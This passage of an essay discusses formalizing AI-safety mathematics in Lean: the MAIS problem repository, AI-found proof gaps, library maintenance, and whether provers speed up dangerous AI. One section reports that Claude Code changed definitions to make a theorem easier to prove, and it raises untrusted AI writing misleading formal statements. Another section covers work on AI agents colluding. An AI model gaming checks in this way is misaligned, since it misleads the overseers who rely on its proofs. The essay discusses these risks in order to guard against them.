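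The MAIS (Math for AI Safety) repository contains open problems, research agendas and unpublished manuscripts, and anyone can submit solutions, corrections or new problems. Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems one night in July 2026, while Levine was asleep. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the repository's first entries.

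Mario Brčić maintains a companion collection, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas. It contains both Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and verdicts on proposed solutions to MAIS problems. Together, the repository and the Atlas already do much of the proposed work.

The largest formalization so far is by Duclaux and colleagues. Compiling the code runs a check that every pairing of programs in the experiments has either a proved outcome or an explicit statement of what remains open. A separate file links each statement, table and figure in the paper to the Lean theorem or script behind it.

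The Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, funded this work. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded grants to 60 projects. It totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Duclaux and colleagues received their grant for "Formal Verification of Collusion in Transparent AI Agents".

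The UK AI Security Institute wanted Lean users from the start. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited them to verify the software that safety work depends on and to formalize mathematical results about safety. Irving had formalized a theorem about AI debate in 2023. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, he called the theorem fairly simple but noted that the basic definitions were now in place for later results.

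It isn't clear who would pay to maintain a shared library. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. A library needs updates for as long as Lean keeps changing, which is usually longer than a research grant lasts.

### Finding errors and repairing proofs

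While checking problems for the MAIS repository, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof of Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which explains why two copies of DupocBot cooperate. Critch's paper had been public since 2016, and a logic journal published it in 2019. Sol also proposed a repair, and in July 2026 Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine reports that a version of the theorem for a specially designed proof system now has a Lean proof.

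An AI found this error by reading ordinary prose, not by using Lean. People also found the false step in Wentworth and Lorell's proof about natural latents by reading the prose. So a field can find serious mistakes without formalizing anything.

Lean is more useful once someone has found the mistake. Other researchers had built on Critch's theorem, so they needed to know whether their results still held after the correction. With prose proofs, someone has to check this by hand. If the proofs are in Lean and a theorem gains a condition, every later proof that uses the theorem stops compiling until someone shows that the condition holds.

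The same is true when a definition changes. Lorell, for example, switched to a different way of measuring the errors of natural latents. If a library had contained 30 theorems about the old measure, Lean could have shown which proofs still worked with the new one, and an AI agent could have tried to repair the rest.

It's hard to say how much work such repairs would take. Claude Code managed one on its second attempt in the Galois project, but Lorell needed about a month to get a Lean proof of a single theorem. Repairs are probably easy if the old argument still mostly works. If it doesn't, finding a new one may be as hard as the original research.

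### Help from outside the field

Specialists normally have to read a newcomer's proof before they can trust it, and agent foundations has few specialists. If the statement is already in Lean, Lean's kernel can check the proof for them. This is partly why strangers could improve Lorell's constant so soon after he posted his theorem. Harder suggests paying bounties for proofs that pass Comparator, so that nobody would have to judge the argument first.

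*From Agents to Axioms* describes a similar system for a learning theory library with 412 theorems and lemmas. The system treats every AI-written change as untrusted. The maintainers accept a change only if the library still compiles, the proofs contain no forbidden shortcuts, and no unexpected axioms appear. A newcomer's proof of an existing statement therefore takes the maintainers almost no time to review, but they still have to think carefully about a newcomer's definition.

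A small field can also benefit from tools and libraries that others build. *AutoformBot* (2026), a system from Meta, used thousands of AI agents to translate 26 textbooks on probability, analysis and other subjects into Lean, producing more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other declarations. Agent foundations researchers could use some of this material, after checking it, instead of writing it themselves.

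### Do the definitions change too fast?

Harder accepts that the field is mostly at a "pre-formalization stage" and lacks good definitions more than it lacks proofs. In particular, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The essay *Agent foundations*, whose subtitle calls the field "not really math, not really science", makes the related point that a definition of an agent has to describe something real, unlike the axioms of pure mathematics.

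This is a good reason not to formalize everything, but some of the field's definitions have lasted, and formalizing those is unlikely to be wasted work. Demski and Berns still use logical inductors as Garrabrant and colleagues defined them in 2016, and FairBot dates from 2014 or earlier.

A library could help even with concepts that nobody has defined. Harder would allow `sorry` in place of a definition if the other statements in the file constrain its meaning enough. Decision theorists could use this to define the word "would". They might require that an agent using the definition takes $10 rather than $5, and that rewriting the agent in another programming language doesn't change its choice. A prover could then search for a definition that meets every requirement or prove that there is none, as Arrow did for voting methods. If it found a silly definition that met them all, the researchers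 would know that they needed more requirements. They would still have to agree on what to require, which they don't in Newcomb's problem.

### Will researchers drift toward what is easy to formalize?

The projects so far suggest this is a real danger. Berns's ModalAgents, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* and the larger project by Duclaux and colleagues all formalize programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such games suit Lean well because the rules are exact and each program has only two actions. Logical induction is at least as important to agent foundations, but it has no reusable library.

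The MAIS repository may add to the problem because GPT-5.6 Sol kept only precisely stated questions. "What should 'would' mean?" is very unlikely to have passed. If newcomers choose their work from this list, they won't see some of the field's hardest questions.

On the other hand, it isn't clear that anyone neglected a harder question to write Lean. Duclaux and colleagues had a grant for their project, and AI agents wrote most of the code. The people who work on definitions are more likely to lose time. Demski spent weeks digesting Claude's results, though that was also how he checked whether the definitions made sense. The evidence doesn't settle the objection, but it suggests leaving as much of the Lean work as possible to newcomers and AI.

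### Are proofs in prose enough?

If AI can find a gap that a journal's reviewers missed, formalizing a short proof in Lean may not be worth the effort when specialists will read it anyway. The argument that Bob's hidden variable determines Alice's, for example, takes only a few sentences.

Lean matters more for proofs that nobody will read. Lorell's proof is one of these, and so are the 96,000 lines that Duclaux and colleagues needed for a single step. AI reviewers can't fully replace Lean's kernel here, since several missed the gaps that GPT-5.6 Sol found while formalizing an algebra paper. *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, a Manifund proposal for a four-month trial, requires Lean proofs because AI can produce results that "look compelling but are quietly wrong".

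Another reason, specific to AI safety, is that people may one day use untrusted AI systems to work on the theory of how to make AI trustworthy. If one copy of such a system writes a proof in prose and another reviews it, the review is worth little, whereas Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

But an untrustworthy AI could still write a misleading statement. Harder has seen Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove, and wants people to practise writing statements themselves while models are only slightly adversarial. Harder also suggests testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formal statements. This would be useful because if people are bad at it, reading an AI's statements gives little protection.

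### Does the theory apply to trained networks?

Some of the Alignment Project's advisers think that safety requires proofs. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University quoted by the UK AI Security Institute, says that provable guarantees suit problems where the solution must withstand "optimization pressure". A system that searches hard for a way around a safeguard may find one that no test revealed. But a theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and nobody has shown that a large neural network meets those of a theorem like FairBot's. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains to connect their simple programs to such networks.

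Some theorems assume very little about how a system works inside. Suppose two AI systems can each see only how the other behaves on a set of tests, and each could be replaced by a version that behaves identically on the tests but differently in the real interaction. Neither system can then make its choice depend on what the other will do in that interaction. Duclaux and colleagues proved that under these conditions, the only equilibria without randomization have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both defect, so they can't sustain collusion. The systems could be neural networks, as long as they come from a fixed finite set and always reach a decision.

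Theory can also suggest experiments. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs that receive partial information about their opponents. In one setting, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80% confident that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, both players defected in every equilibrium. At 48%, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues expect more information to increase cooperation between frontier language models too, which researchers could test.

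Other work starts with trained networks. One MAIS problem reduces the coin game to a single dimension and places the coin at random in a small fraction of the training episodes. The problem is to find how likely a two-layer network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin". Mathematicians know the answer for linear policies, but not for networks of finite size, even with only two neurons in the middle layer. An answer would describe something that gradient descent actually produces, though it would still be a long way from a theory of language models.

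Formalizing a theorem in Lean helps by listing its assumptions in one place, so that an engineer can check them against a particular system, though Lean can't make those assumptions true of a real system.

### Could better provers speed up dangerous AI?

In 2024 Kosoy argued that a safety-conscious project to build provers for agent foundations would do more good than harm, provided that it didn't leak dangerous knowledge or use it for other purposes. Part of the appeal for her was that as AI became more capable and dangerous, it could also help more with alignment theory.

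Provers might speed up AI by proving theorems that lead to better systems. Kosoy wasn't very worried about this, because theorems weren't the main source of progress in AI. She thought that if they became the main source, it would mean researchers finally understood what they were building, which would be great news.

Some evidence now supports her critic's worry that research on provers would improve AI reasoning in general. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, where a computer can check the answers, can improve a model's reasoning in other subjects. The critic also doubted that a small, secretive project could afford enough computing power.

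Kosoy's case for a separate project has weakened because general-purpose models are now so good at proving theorems. In 2024, such a project could have given the field something it had no other way to get. Today it would have to spend a great deal to outperform those models, and any new method it discovered might still leak.

A shared library would probably have very little effect on AI capabilities. Nobody has to build a prover to create the library. The library could conceivably help train a prover, since Lean's verdicts can serve as rewards in training, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, but AI companies already have plenty of formal mathematics to train on. A few hundred statements about agents would add less than 1% to the output of AutoformBot alone.

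### What to formalize first

A reasonable rule is to start by formalizing results that others already build on, if the definitions are stable and the statement is much shorter than the proof. Mistakes in such results do the most damage, a formalization with stable definitions is unlikely to go out of date, and people can check the statement without reading the proof.

By this rule, the corrected version of Critch's theorem should come near the top. Several results about cooperation depend on it, and the original proof had a gap that went unnoticed for ten years. Duclaux and colleagues have proved what they need for their own proof system. A general version would let others use the theorem for other proof systems without repeating the work.

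Logical induction is probably the most useful topic that nobody has properly formalized. The definition is ten years old, the proof that logical inductors exist is long, and Demski and Berns's model of trust depends on both. Existing libraries contain much of the necessary logic and complexity theory.

Lorell's theorem about natural latents can be stated in one line, and its proof already exists in Lean. Adding the theorem to a library would take little work, and people could keep improving its constant there.

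Formalizing Demski and Berns's results about trust should wait until Demski has finished writing them up and settled on a definition of trust for logical inductors. Until then, a Lean file with the candidate definitions and a few test lemmas would be enough. Even candidate definitions of "would" can wait, and the library should begin with the test cases that decision theorists agree on.
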